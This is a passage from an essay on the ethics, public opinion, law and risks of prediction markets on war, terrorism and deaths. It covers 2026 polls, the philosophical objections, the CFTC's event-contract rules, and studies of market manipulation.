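These are guesses, since the list of 51 includes no bet on war or terrorism and no prediction market. The closest items are gambling, life insurance, mercenary armies and an algorithm that a company sells to a hospital to predict patients' life expectancy. In one question, people rated how taboo they considered each sale, and the averages ran from 1.96 for alcohol to 6.14 for a bride-price.

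| Item | Average taboo rating | Rank among the 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercenary armies | 4.62 | 12 |
| Permits to pollute | 4.55 | 14 |
| Kidney from a living person | 4.40 | 17 |
| Algorithm that predicts life expectancy | 3.60 | 35 |
| Gambling | 3.44 | 37 |
| Life insurance | 2.53 | 49 |

The gap between the algorithm and gambling is too small to mean much, but both rank well above life insurance. When a hospital buys an algorithm, nobody places a bet or profits from a patient's death. Respondents may have disliked having a machine estimate how long people will live, or they may have feared that the hospital would deny treatment to patients with poor prospects. One item cannot separate these reasons, but it is slight evidence that some unease about forecasting deaths would remain even without a bet.

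A high repugnance rating does not mean that a government will ban the sale. The British respondents found carbon emissions trading highly repugnant, although it is legal in Britain. In the table, permits to pollute rank above the sale of a kidney, which is illegal in most of the world. Surveys like this one measure how people feel when asked, not whether anyone will act on the feeling.

### What Americans say about betting on war

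Large commercial markets have since made betting on war a practical question. Politico's *Americans draw a new line in the betting bonanza* (2026) explains that the US regulator bars American exchanges from offering such bets, but Polymarket's international platform has offered trading tied to the war in Iran. Pollsters asked Americans about bets on war at least five times in 2026.

News organisations commissioned three of the polls. Prentice and Lange (2026) describe the newest and largest in *Most Americans oppose betting on elections, government events, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Public First, a British firm, carried out Politico's poll. The percentages for war and terrorism come from *Americans Oppose Election Prediction Markets, Poll Finds*, a summary on the financial news site Blockport, while Politico's article mentions only that majorities wanted both kinds of bet to be illegal. Scripps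 News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading* presents a survey by Talker Research.

The other two polls came from organisations that try to influence policy as well as study opinion. Data for Progress says it both measures and moves public opinion, according to Legal Sports Report's *Prediction Markets Face Uncertain Public Backing As Legal Pressure Grows*. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* quotes the Data for Progress question on government actions. Navigator Research's *Prediction Markets* (2026) prints its questions in full, and Navigator's pollsters describe their work as guidance for allies, elected leaders and the press.

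| Source | Who answered, and when in 2026 | Question in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 1,200 likely voters, 13–15 March, for Data for Progress | Should sites allow bets on government actions, from politicians' speeches to US military strikes? | No 59%, yes 28% |
| Navigator Research | Half of 1,000 registered voters, 2–6 April | Should Congress ban everyone from betting on government actions such as war and laws? | Yes 49%, no 28% |
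| Navigator Research | The other half | Should there be a ban for people with inside information? | Yes 67%, no 18% |
| Scripps News | 2,000 registered voters, 14–22 April | Does betting on elections or military operations concern you? | Yes, more than 70% |
| Blockport | US adults, published in June, for Politico | Should bets on war and on terrorism be legal? | War: no 57%. Terrorism: no 64% |
| Prentice and Lange | 4,506 adults, 30 September–5 October | Do you support or oppose betting on US military actions? | Oppose 65%, support 8% |

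Opponents outnumber supporters in every row. Data for Progress found majorities against the bets among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Respondents in both the Reuters and Politico polls objected more to bets on war or military action than to bets on elections, and least to bets on sports. In the Reuters poll, 65 percent opposed bets on military action, 60 percent on election results and 43 percent on professional sports. In Politico's poll, 64 percent would make bets on terrorism illegal, 57 percent bets on war, 44 percent bets on elections and 23 percent bets on sports.

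These figures help to separate a dislike of gambling from an objection to war as its subject. Since 65 percent oppose bets on military action and only 43 percent oppose bets on sports, at least 22 percent of adults must oppose bets on military action but not on sports. By the same arithmetic, at least 34 percent in Politico's poll would outlaw bets on war but not on sports. Many of the remaining opponents may be against betting in general, and about three-quarters of respondents in the Reuters poll regarded prediction markets as a form of gambling. An objection to betting could disappear if the forecasters had no money at stake, but an objection to war as a subject might not.

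### How the wording moves the answer

Navigator's poll included an experiment that split the sample and asked each half a different question about bets on "war, laws, and other actions" by the government. Support was 49 percent for banning everyone from such bets and 67 percent for banning elected officials, their staff and others with inside information. If about 500 people answered each version, chance would very rarely produce a gap of 18 points. The questions also differed in a smaller way, since only the one about banning everyone described the ban as a proposal in Congress.

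Someone who wants to stop everyone from betting on war should logically want to stop insiders too, so the extra 18 points probably come from people who would let the general public bet on a war but not officials. Their complaint is about unfairness or leaks, and a rule that kept officials out would largely meet it. In Verasight's *Most say officials shouldn't trade on prediction markets at all* (2026), 68 percent said officials should not trade even if they have no inside information, and another 21 percent would stop them only if they do.

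Poll results also depend on whether the question asks about supporting a bet or allowing it. Only 8 percent told Ipsos that they support bets on US military actions, but 28 percent told Data for Progress that sites should be able to offer bets on government actions. One reason is that a person can dislike a bet and still think it should be legal. Another is that Data for Progress asked about speeches and military strikes in one question, so some of the 28 percent may have been thinking of speeches. The polls were also six months apart and sampled different groups, so the exact size of the difference is hard to interpret.

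Polls get the highest percentages when they ask whether people are concerned. In the Data for Progress poll, 82 percent were concerned about markets on terrorism and 78 percent about markets on assassination. But respondents may be concerned about leaks, violence, cheating or indecency, and the totals do not distinguish among these reasons. Many people also express concern about more familiar kinds of betting. Scripps found that 49 percent of voters were concerned even about sports betting platforms, so the military figure of more than 70 percent should be compared with that baseline.

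Polls by companies in the industry have found more favorable views. *Nationwide Survey Results*, a poll by Kalshi, the largest American prediction exchange, reports that 70 percent of voters believe Americans should be able to "invest in specific outcomes". Its examples were the price of gold, an election and agricultural futures, and they did not include war or use the word "bet". FiftyPlusOne notes that when Ipsos asked for the American Institute for Boys and Men whether trading event contracts was closer to gambling or to investing, 61 percent chose gambling and 8 percent chose investing. Kalshi's question therefore described trading in a way that most people reject.

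Paradigm, an investor in Kalshi, paid for a survey in which voters were more cautious. Thirty-five percent wanted prediction markets to be legal in general, and another 24 percent wanted them to be legal in some cases. Forty-five percent thought sports betting should be legal, and 57 percent thought casinos should be.

Asking about prediction markets in general can also hide objections to particular kinds. In Navigator's poll, 52 percent favoured keeping prediction markets legal in some form, and only 18 percent wanted to outlaw them. Yet when the same pollsters asked about markets on government actions such as war, more people supported a complete ban than opposed it. This matches Roth's contrast of 2003, in which most people tolerate general prediction markets but not markets on war.

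### Forecasts without a bet

The questions described in accounts of these polls all concerned commercial betting. None asked about a market that a government would run for its own warning system, as the Pentagon planned to do, or about a contest for points, a poll of salaried analysts or an AI forecaster. The polls therefore don't show whether people who told Ipsos that they oppose bets on US military actions would also object to an analyst or software putting the chance of the same action at 30 percent.

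The pollsters also did not ask anyone to choose between allowing a market on terrorism and losing a warning that the market might have given. Roth would expect some opponents to refuse that choice, and a poll that offered it could at least count them.

Most respondents also knew little about prediction markets. *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It* (Harty and Cousens, 2026) reports that 54 percent of voters had recently heard nothing about them. A Polymarket spokesperson told Reuters that the public would need time to learn about the markets and see their value. That may be right, but these polls do not test it. The Harris poll by the National Council on Problem Gambling (NCPG, 2026) came closer to testing it by explaining that prices represent probabilities before asking any questions. But it then asked what prediction markets most resemble, not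 whether anyone should bet on a war.

Some of the respondents who spoke to Reuters had objections that more information would probably not change. Michael Clark, a conservative who lives outside Dallas, objected to the betting itself because he thought it was not good for a society to bet on how things will turn out. Ronna Schmoker, a Democrat from a Dallas suburb, believed people should make their own decisions but wanted guardrails, so better rules might satisfy her.

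Studies of other disputed markets suggest that a market's design can matter as much as its subject. In *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026) found that support for surrogacy, payment for organs and price rises in emergencies depends on the trade-offs people perceive, and on whether the rules can separate payment from the decision about who receives the goods. That separation is hard in a prediction market, because the payment for being right about a war is the price of the contract. A tournament can pay people for their accuracy over hundreds of questions, or pay them nothing.

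An experiment could test whether the public objects to betting on national security events or to the government forecasting them at all. Researchers would describe one event, such as a coup in an allied country, and tell separate groups that the government estimates its likelihood through a cash market, a contest for points, a panel of analysts or an AI model. Half of each group would first read an accurate account of how the method works. If most of the opposition disappeared without cash, people would be objecting to the betting. If opposition to the panel and the AI model were about as strong as opposition to the cash market, people would be objecting to the forecasting itself.

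## Is it wrong to profit from predicting deaths?

Most Americans polled in 2026 opposed bets on war, but people can dislike something that is not wrong. To see whether the dislike has a reason behind it, it helps to imagine a bet with no bad effects. A retired teacher buys 100 contracts at 30 cents each that each pay $1 if more than 50 American soldiers die in a war during the next three months. She cannot affect the fighting, knows no secrets and tells nobody about the bet. Fifty-three soldiers die, and she makes $70. Whether such bets could tempt someone to kill or give away military plans is a separate question. The objection here is that she did something wrong even though her bet left nobody worse off except the trader who sold her the contracts.

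### A stake in strangers' deaths

"People shouldn't be rooting for people to die because they placed a bet," Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said in 2026, after Kalshi had taken bets on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would stay in power. In *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?*, the philosopher Boyd (2026) asks whether betting on an event is the same as rooting for it. Someone can bet on a bad hurricane season simply because they expect one. And a football fan can want to win a bet without wanting the other team's supporters to be miserable, although they will be. Boyd thinks the football fan's excuse fails when the bet is on a death, or on something that leads to death as directly as nuclear war does. The teacher may be sorry about every soldier, but once 50 have died, the next death is worth $100 to her.

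This leaves out the person who sold her the contracts, who profits if the soldiers live. Boyd thinks that bet is also unsavoury and turns to Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as a means. On this view, both traders do wrong because they use the soldiers' lives to make money. Boyd admits that the same reasoning seems to condemn a bet on a basketball game, and settles on the narrower claim that betting on death shows a callousness that betting on sport does not.

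The political philosopher Michael Sandel is more concerned with what markets do to attitudes. Sandel (2013), restating the argument of his book *What Money Can't Buy*, holds that market thinking has spread into parts of life that other values used to govern, including health, child-rearing and criminal justice. Money can buy a kidney on the black market, but that does not settle whether the law should allow the sale. According to a critical review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Sandel believes that selling certain things changes how people regard them and demeans the people who trade. The teacher might otherwise have felt grief or anger at a casualty report, but now compares the number in it with 50.

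Betting on deaths is most clearly wrong when the bets serve no purpose. The London Review of Books piece on *What Money Can't Buy* mentions two of Sandel's examples, the Ghoul Pool and stiffs.com, where people bet on which celebrities will die during the year. Sandel treats terrorism futures as a harder case because their supporters wanted to save lives. In his book, he allows that a society might have to accept such a market if it prevented attacks better than anything else, as long as people still saw it as a moral loss.

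Richey (2005), in *Thoughts on the Theory and Practice of Speculative Markets qua Event Predictors*, says that a PAM investor who had nothing to do with terrorism but made money from an attack would be a new kind of war profiteer. The comparison is imperfect, because a profiteer who overcharges an army for boots takes money from the war effort, while a bettor takes it from another bettor or from the subsidy. Still, both get richer from a calamity. So do undertakers and surgeons, but they are paid for a service, and defenders of PAM would say the same of a trader whose bet improves a forecast.

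Richey also proposes an "eeww" test: where no formal principle applies, an uneasy reaction is a sign that something is probably wrong. Richey admits that the test is conservative and that people have applied it to genetically modified crops and stem-cell research. PAM failed it, and Richey does not explain why. Unease is a reason to look for a wrong but does not identify one, so an informed critic needs a specific objection, such as the teacher's $100 interest in the next death.

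Government sponsorship raises a further objection. An essay from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics describes senators in 2003 as aghast that the Defense Department had created "investment speculation in the possibility of assassination and terrorism". Citizens can avoid a commercial site that takes bets on a war, but the Pentagon acts in their name when it subsidizes such a market. It also has duties that a website does not. PAM would have offered contracts on US military casualties, so the department that sent soldiers into danger would have helped reward people for correctly guessing how many would die.

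### The case that the harm is mild

Weijers and Richardson (2014), in *A Moral Analysis of Effective Prediction Markets on Terrorism*, answer charges of this kind. They set aside doubts about whether a market on terrorism would work, assume that it does, and ask whether it would still be immoral. They consider three charges:

- The market affects traders' characters by giving them a reason to hope for an attack, even if they would never help to carry one out.
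- The market desensitises society to tragic events.
- The market disrespects important ideals.

They conclude that these charges, even taken together, amount only to offence and mild or fleeting harm. They add that governments already gather intelligence by methods that are clearly worse in the same respects, and that a government must sometimes cause minor harm to protect its citizens. They think the duty to protect citizens outweighs the objections, so they recommend more research into whether such markets work.

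The comparison with other intelligence methods is a strong reply to critics who accept those methods. Agencies pay informants inside violent groups, and an informant who warns of a massacre earns money from predicting deaths, much as a trader would. A critic can answer that agencies do this reluctantly and with a few people, whereas a public market invites everyone to take part. That is a good argument against a public market but a weaker one against a closed market.

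The finding of mild harm is less decisive, because the objection about disrespect does not depend on harm. A better reply is that a market designed to stop attacks shows concern for life, just as a town that pays people to report smoke takes fires seriously. Whether the teacher's bet is disrespectful would then depend partly on the market's purpose.

Whether betting on deaths desensitises people is a factual question, and the size of the market matters to it. PAM would have started with a hundred testers holding $100 each. In 2026, trading on the date of a US strike on Iran reached $529 million on Polymarket, according to The New Republic's *Prediction Markets Are Eroding Our Civic Soul*. The article also complains that newspapers now report war odds as news. The trading volume shows that many people are exposed to such bets, but not that they care less about the victims.

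### Where the defence needs a working, public market

Weijers and Richardson justify the market by the lives it could protect, so their defence fails if the market protects none. Richey argues that a market on attacks would defeat itself. If the authorities saw the price rise and stopped the attack, the contract would pay nothing. Traders would foresee this and not buy, so the price would never rise.

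Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an attack happens usually trades at 1 cent, and a trader learns of a real plot. If the authorities stop nine in ten of the plots they hear about, the contract is worth 10 cents once they are alerted. The trader can profitably push the price from 1 cent to 10, and officials who understand the market can treat that rise as a warning. If the authorities stop every plot they hear about, the contract is worth nothing and the trader has no reason to buy. Richey is right that good policing weakens the signal, but wrong to conclude that the market could never work.

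A different contract could fix this by paying out if an attack takes place or is foiled. The trader would then earn the same amount in both cases, which would also weaken the moral objection. But the operator would have to confirm foiled plots, and agencies often want to keep those secret.

Richey also argues that the designers must list an attack before anyone can bet on it, so they have already done the work the market was meant to do. But naming a possible attack is much easier than judging how likely it is. Still, the market would probably miss attacks nobody had thought to list.

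Weijers and Richardson's defence also depends on the government's duty to protect its citizens. They treat the state's involvement as a large part of the justification, whereas the senators of 2003 thought it made the betting worse. A commercial exchange has no such duty, and because it earns its money from trading, it has a reason to choose questions that attract bettors, whether or not anyone can act on the answers. Polymarket has defended its Middle East markets as a source of "accurate, unbiased forecasts for the most important events to society", and its prices may sometimes be useful.

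A market's design can show which view fits it. A question about a planned attack might let someone prevent the attack. A forecast of US casualties might help Congress judge the human toll of a war, but a commander could not use it to decide which patrol to call back.

### How life insurance became respectable

People once found life insurance repugnant too. In a lecture covered by The Daily Utah Chronicle (2013), Sandel described an eighteenth-century London tavern where people bet on whether departing ships and crews they had no connection with would arrive safely. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, some people insured ships they did not own, hoping the ships would sink, and in 1765 people bet on whether a group of German refugees would live or die.

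Parliament responded with an act of 1774 that let people insure a life only if the death would affect them. Lawyers call this connection an insurable interest. A wife can insure her husband because she would lose his company and income, and a lender can insure a borrower up to the amount of the debt, but neither can insure a stranger.

US Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained the reason for such rules in *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911). He wrote that insurance on a life in which the holder has no interest is a pure wager that gives the holder "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". A wife who insures her husband's life also receives money when he dies, but in an ordinary marriage she loses more than she gains.

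Holmes nevertheless ruled for a doctor who had bought a patient's policy for $100 and a promise to pay the remaining premiums. The patient had taken out the policy honestly and needed money for an operation, and Holmes thought a person should be able to sell something he owned. So the law restricted who could take out a policy more tightly than who could later own it.

Investors later created the viatical industry, which bought life insurance policies from dying people. The Humanist's *What Money Can't Buy* gives the example of a person with a $100,000 policy and a year to live, who sells it for $50,000. Before premiums, the investor doubles the money if the seller dies after one year, as expected, but earns only about 19 percent a year if the seller lives for four years. Warren Chisum, a Texas legislator who campaigned against programmes for people with AIDS, invested $200,000 in the policies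 of six AIDS patients and boasted in 1994 that he would make more the sooner they died.

Companies also gained a financial stake in their workers' deaths. The blog post *What Money Can't (Shouldn't) Buy* (2018) quotes Sandel's book on how insurers persuaded most state legislatures in the 1980s to let firms insure the lives of employees of every rank. The insurance industry called this "janitors insurance", and tax breaks made it attractive.

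Defenders of prediction markets can point out that people got used to life insurance, as the low taboo ratings in Leuker and colleagues' surveys confirm. But the law had also changed life insurance by forbidding strangers to take out policies, so people came to accept it as protection for families. Bets on strangers' lives remained disreputable, and the viatical trade revived the old complaint even though the dying sellers had agreed to it and needed the money. Consent also matters, and the soldiers in the teacher's bet had not given it. A retirement fund saves money when a pensioner dies early, but few people think this insults the pensioner, who chose the arrangement and benefits from it.

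### What would count as an interest in an intelligence market?

In a betting market, the closest equivalent to a widow's life insurance is a hedge. A shipping company that would lose $1 million if war closed a strait could buy contracts that paid $1 million if it did. The payout would replace a loss, so the company would have no reason to welcome the war. But a market limited to hedgers would exclude most of the people whose knowledge an agency wants, such as a scholar who has studied one army for twenty years but has no potential loss to hedge.

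An agency could instead admit only people whose job is to prevent the event. A counterterrorism analyst has a professional interest in the attack failing, which small winnings would be unlikely to outweigh. PAM's website promised traders that DARPA would not know who they were, which would have made this restriction impossible to enforce.

The agency could also remove the counter interest from the contract. Paying for foiled plots does part of this, as does replacing questions that pay out only on deaths with questions about troop movements, ceasefires or elections. Holmes's worry would not apply to a trader who bets that a threatened leader will survive, since that trader gains if the leader lives. Boyd's argument from dignity would still apply, which is one reason to think it is too broad.

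### How the objection entered American law

Congress wrote this objection into the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. One provision lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American exchanges for event contracts, block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, sets out the history. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said it would prevent markets that "allow citizens to profit from devastating events". The only recorded debate was a short exchange between Lincoln and Senator Dianne Feinstein.

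Congress gave the regulator a choice. By contrast, the same law banned futures on cinema box-office receipts outright.

The CFTC's 2011 rule was stricter than the statute, barring exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" the listed activities. The rule did not define those activities, and the law firm Cahill notes that nearly every attempt to apply it has caused a dispute. The CFTC had formally used its power to block contracts only twice, both times on elections. In 2026 it concluded that its reasoning in both cases had been mistaken, and that it must judge each contract rather than apply an automatic ban.

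The June proposal also clarified when a contract involves one of the listed activities. The test is whether the event that decides the payout is part of that activity. The CFTC gave these examples:

| The contract pays according to | Does it involve a listed activity? |
|---|---|
| Whether a specified terrorist attack happens | Yes, terrorism |
| Whether a particular foreign head of state is killed | Yes, assassination |
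| Whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz | Yes, war |
| How much crude oil passes through the strait | No |

Traders could profit from the same war through either of the last two contracts. Richey raised this problem in 2005, when PAM's designers planned to revive it without government backing or contracts on violence. Traders would still have profited from the oil shocks and falling investment that help to cause terrorism, and Richey doubted that an indirect link made this innocent. But that argument would also condemn much ordinary oil trading. No death triggers the oil contract's payout, and a shipping company might use the contract to insure against a real loss. Lincoln, who has since left the Senate, made a similar distinction in an April 2026 letter to the CFTC. She wrote that it should prohibit contracts on specific terrorist acts, assassinations of named people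 and military operations, but allow those that help people to manage real economic risks.

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule does not automatically ban any contracts, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), but the CFTC expects to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases. The CFTC must start a review within 10 days of a contract's listing and has 90 days to decide, unless the exchange agrees to an extension. If it issues no order in that time, the contract can stay on the market.

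The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so in early December the 2011 version still applies. The 2010 provision is unchanged. Most of the review factors that EconoTimes lists concern how well a market works, including whether it helps people hedge or discover prices and whether anyone could manipulate it or misuse confidential information. Lincoln's moral purpose is easier to see in the expectation that contracts on war and killing will fail the review.

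These rules cover exchanges that register with the CFTC. The agency's staff have also long tolerated two small non-profit markets. The terms for one of them, PredictIt, allow contracts on economic indicators and on political questions that do not involve war, terrorism or assassination.

### Kalshi's contract on Iran's supreme leader

The best-known recent test of the legal and moral line on profiting from death was Kalshi's contract on whether Khamenei would lose power. He died in office in early 2026, during the US attack on Iran. Many traders who had bet on his removal expected to win, but Kalshi does not allow markets tied directly to death, and it treated him as having ruled until he died. According to The New Republic, those who had bet on his removal got nothing, and some sued.

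Critics complained that Kalshi had let people bet on a killing, while traders complained that it had not paid them when the killing happened. In 2003, critics had misunderstood what PAM would offer, but in Kalshi's case some of the customers misunderstood the contract. Their lawsuits show that they were willing to profit from Khamenei's death. A trader who had read the rules was betting on a resignation or a coup that left Khamenei alive, so The New Republic goes too far in arguing that everyone in the market was betting on death. Even so, a foreign attack was an obvious way for his rule to end, and many people reading a short question about losing power would think that being killed in one counted.

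The magazine's article says Kalshi refunded $2.2 million in fees but did not refund losses, but Kalshi told the magazine that it had used its own money to repay all fees and all net losses. Kalshi's statement is the better evidence because the company was describing its own payments and the magazine printed the statement without disputing it, though Kalshi had an obvious interest in looking generous.

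The refund would not have satisfied everyone. A customer who had bought 100 contracts at 40 cents would have got back the $40 and the fee, but would have expected $100 and felt $60 short. Whether Kalshi owed that $60 depends on whether its rules were clear enough when people bought.

A clause on death can also shift the interest in a leader's death from one group of traders to the other. If a contract on his losing power pays the other side when he dies, anyone who bet that he would stay has a reason to welcome his death in office, because it rules out a later defeat. An exchange could avoid most of this problem by settling every contract at the last price before the death, so that the death itself changes nobody's position. It would have to choose the moment carefully, since rumours of a strike might already have moved the price.

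It is unclear whether the CFTC's new approach would cover a contract like Kalshi's. Under the June wording, a contract on whether a foreign leader is killed involves assassination, but one on whether he resigns does not. A contract on a coup is harder to classify, because the CFTC meant to read "war" broadly enough to include violence by organised groups.

### Which designs the objection reaches

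The objection is strongest against a commercial market on deaths. The operator earns fees, strangers gain when people die, and the people whose deaths decide the payout have not consented. Weijers and Richardson's defence does not cover this case, because it rests on a government's duty to protect its citizens. Someone who understood every rule of the teacher's contract could still object to it. The objection is much weaker against a contract on a ceasefire, or one that lets a shipping company insure its cargo.

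A government market that pays cash can be justified only if its forecasts help to save lives. PAM produced no evidence that they would, because the Pentagon cancelled it before it opened. Limiting the market to officials and paying out when plots are foiled would answer part of the objection. A contract on the number of American soldiers killed would still be hard to justify, because the state owes those soldiers special loyalty and the contract's price would do little to protect them.

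The objection mostly disappears when no money is involved. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 80 percent still looks better if people die, with a Brier score of 0.04 if the attack happens and 0.64 if it does not (lower is better). But a pathologist can also be pleased to have made the right diagnosis, and hardly anyone calls that profiting from death. Tournaments with cash prizes fall between betting markets and unpaid forecasting. If one prize depends on 200 questions, a single attack will rarely change who wins, though the last open question could decide a close contest.

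## Could bets reward violence or false reports?

Unlike the retired teacher who bet on American casualties, a militia commander who made the same bet could influence the fighting, and might carry out an attack to win. An adversary might trade at a loss to mislead an agency that watches the price. A bettor with no part in the war might pressure the person whose report settles the contract. These dangers need different safeguards, and a rule that prevents one can make another worse.

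### What an attacker could win

A perverse incentive is a reward that gives someone a reason to cause harm. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who starts buying at a price p can gain at most b × ln(1 ÷ p) if the event happens. When b is $100 and a contract on an attack sells for 2 cents, the limit is 100 × ln 50, or about $391. To come within about a dollar of that, the attacker would have to spend $459 pushing the price to 99 cents, and would lose all of it if the plot failed.

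Opening ten accounts would not help an attacker, because the limit depends on the price, not the number of buyers. The limit rises if other traders have already pushed the price down. From a starting price of 0.1 cents, an attacker could win up to $691, and the extra $300 would come from those traders. PAM also planned to cap individual bets at a few tens of dollars. With b at $100, a $30 bet that started at 2 cents would win about $262.

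*Roll the bones* (2003), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, argued that bets on unlikely targets would pay so well that terrorists could profit from very small stakes. At a fixed price of 0.1 cents, $100 would buy 100,000 contracts and pay out $100,000. But under the logarithmic rule each purchase raises the price, so the same $100 buys only 745 contracts, for a profit of $645. The argument is stronger for a large exchange, where many people may be willing to sell at 0.1 cents.

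An agency could raise b to attract better-informed traders, but the attacker's prize would grow in proportion. The table compares that prize with the average profit of an honest trader who knows the true chance is 20 percent when the price is 2 cents.

| b | Most an attacker could win, starting at 2 cents | Average profit of the honest trader |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $391 | $30 |
| $1,000 | $3,912 | $298 |
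| $10,000 | $39,120 | $2,982 |

For the attacker to win $1 million, the agency would have to set b at about $256,000.

Ordinary financial markets already offer larger profits from attacks than betting markets would. When trading resumed on 17 September 2001, shares in American Airlines' parent company fell 40 percent and those in United's fell 43 percent. Someone who had sold $910 of United's shares short, by borrowing and selling them, then buying them back after the fall, would have made $391. The economist Kip Viscusi worried that people might launch attacks to collect on their bets, and Econlib's *Viscusi on Risk* (2007) replied that it is much easier to profit from terrorism in regular markets. This reply works best for attacks on large companies or oil supplies. The murder of a minister in a small country might hardly move any share price, so a betting contract on it could create a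 new reward.

Commercial prediction markets have no such limit, because traders win each other's money. People traded $529 million on the date of a US strike on Iran and more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel on a particular day in March 2026. The economist Rajiv Sethi, quoted on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, describes an account that made $134,000 from Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Sethi is more worried that a state or an armed group could build up a large position before carrying out an attack. It could also buy contracts, make threats until the price rose, and sell without attacking.

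Contracts on dates are especially easy to exploit. An army that has already decided to attack may lose little by choosing the day on which a bet pays out, so a bet far too small to start a war can still influence when the violence happens. *Betting on risk changes the world* (Harford, 2026) makes a similar point about trivial events. People have bet on whether Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, would say "Good afternoon" at a press conference. Knowing the answer is almost useless, but the bet gives someone a reason to bribe or threaten him.

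Harford gives the example of insurers who, in the early 1960s, found they were paying very large sums for lost limbs in the Florida panhandle. One man who lost a foot had policies with several dozen companies and was carrying a tourniquet. Another shot off his own foot 12 hours after buying insurance. Injuring oneself is very different from killing strangers, but these cases show that some people will do serious harm for a payout. The danger from large public markets is plausible but unproven, as neither Harford nor Sethi describes an attack that someone carried out to win a bet.

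### Suspicious trades before 11 September 2001

The best-studied test of whether terrorists bet on their own attacks comes from the stock market. A put option gains value when a share falls, and a call option gains value when it rises. On 6 September 2001, investors traded 25.4 puts on United Airlines for every call. On 10 September, the ratio for American Airlines was 6.09. Many commentators thought the normal ratio was about one, and television journalists asked whether Osama bin Laden had profited from the attacks.

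*Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001* (Poteshman, 2006) compared these figures with trading since 1990 in options on the 1,000 largest companies. In the four trading days before the attacks, the highest ratio of puts to calls for either airline exceeded 97 percent of the daily values in the comparison. But that ratio counts both buyers and sellers of puts, and only the buyers gain when a share falls. A ratio that separated bets on a fall from bets on a rise was close to the middle of the range for four-day periods.

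A third measure, unusually heavy buying of puts, was higher than in 96 percent of such periods. Poteshman thought this was the clearest sign because buying puts was the most straightforward way to profit from the attacks. He concluded that the trading was consistent with advance knowledge. Poteshman also gave reasons for caution. The ratio for American reached 7.74 on 7 November, higher than on 10 September, and one of its planes crashed in New York five days later, but investigators all but ruled out terrorism. An analyst had also advised clients to sell American's shares the week before the attacks.

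The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded that each unusual trade had an innocent explanation. In the passage that Snopes quotes, the Commission found that one American institutional investor "with no conceivable ties to al Qaeda" had bought 95 percent of the United puts on 6 September. As part of the same strategy, the investor bought 115,000 shares in American, which would have made little sense for someone who knew the attacks were coming.

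The Commission's finding is the stronger evidence, because trading volumes can reveal unusual activity but not who was responsible for it. If the plotters ignored a market this large, they are unlikely to have bothered with one that paid $391. But the hijackers expected to die, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a hired gunman, or an official who can choose the date of an air strike, would act.

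### Trading to mislead an agency

Some attackers might accept losing money on bets that mislead officials. If officials send guards wherever bets on an attack have the highest price, a group planning to bomb an embassy could bet against an attack there and in favour of one elsewhere. Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2003 that a market with few participants could create a false sense of security or false alarm.

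The first laboratory experiments were reassuring. Hanson and two colleagues ran one in which some traders earned more when the typical price was higher. The other traders knew this and allowed for it, so the price remained informative. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added onlookers who had to guess an asset's value from the market alone. Some traders were paid to move the onlookers' guesses toward a set target, whether or not it was correct. These traders tried to move the price, but the onlookers' guesses were no less accurate.

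Manipulators in both experiments lost their own money when they traded badly, which probably restrained them. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed that restraint. David Porter had helped to design PAM.

Eight people traded a contract that would end up worth either 100 or 0. Each had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Each clue favouring 100 doubles the odds that the contract is worth 100, and each clue against it halves them. If six of the eight clues favour 100, the odds are 16 to 1, so the best estimate of the probability is 94 percent. Onlookers watched the trading and invested according to what they thought the contract was worth.

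In most rounds of one session, the researchers added a manipulator who knew the true answer, held a third of all the cash and earned money only when the onlookers invested wrongly. Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate was 0.69, or 0.59 when the traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so prices were practically uninformative. The average price stayed between 46 and 72 in all twenty rounds, whatever the true answer.

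The researchers deliberately gave the manipulators every advantage and ran only one session of each kind, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other groups. They also found that offers nobody had yet accepted remained informative, so an agency might learn more from the full list of offers than from the latest price.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested much smaller manipulations in live markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone on each of 817 questions on Manifold. The site uses its own currency, and users could not cash out their winnings but could turn them into charitable donations. The researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

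| Time since the bets | Average gap between the raised and the lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | About 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. The researchers attribute the persistence to traders learning from the price itself, since someone who sees an unexpectedly high price may assume that another trader knows something. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders or more comments, and in those whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus.

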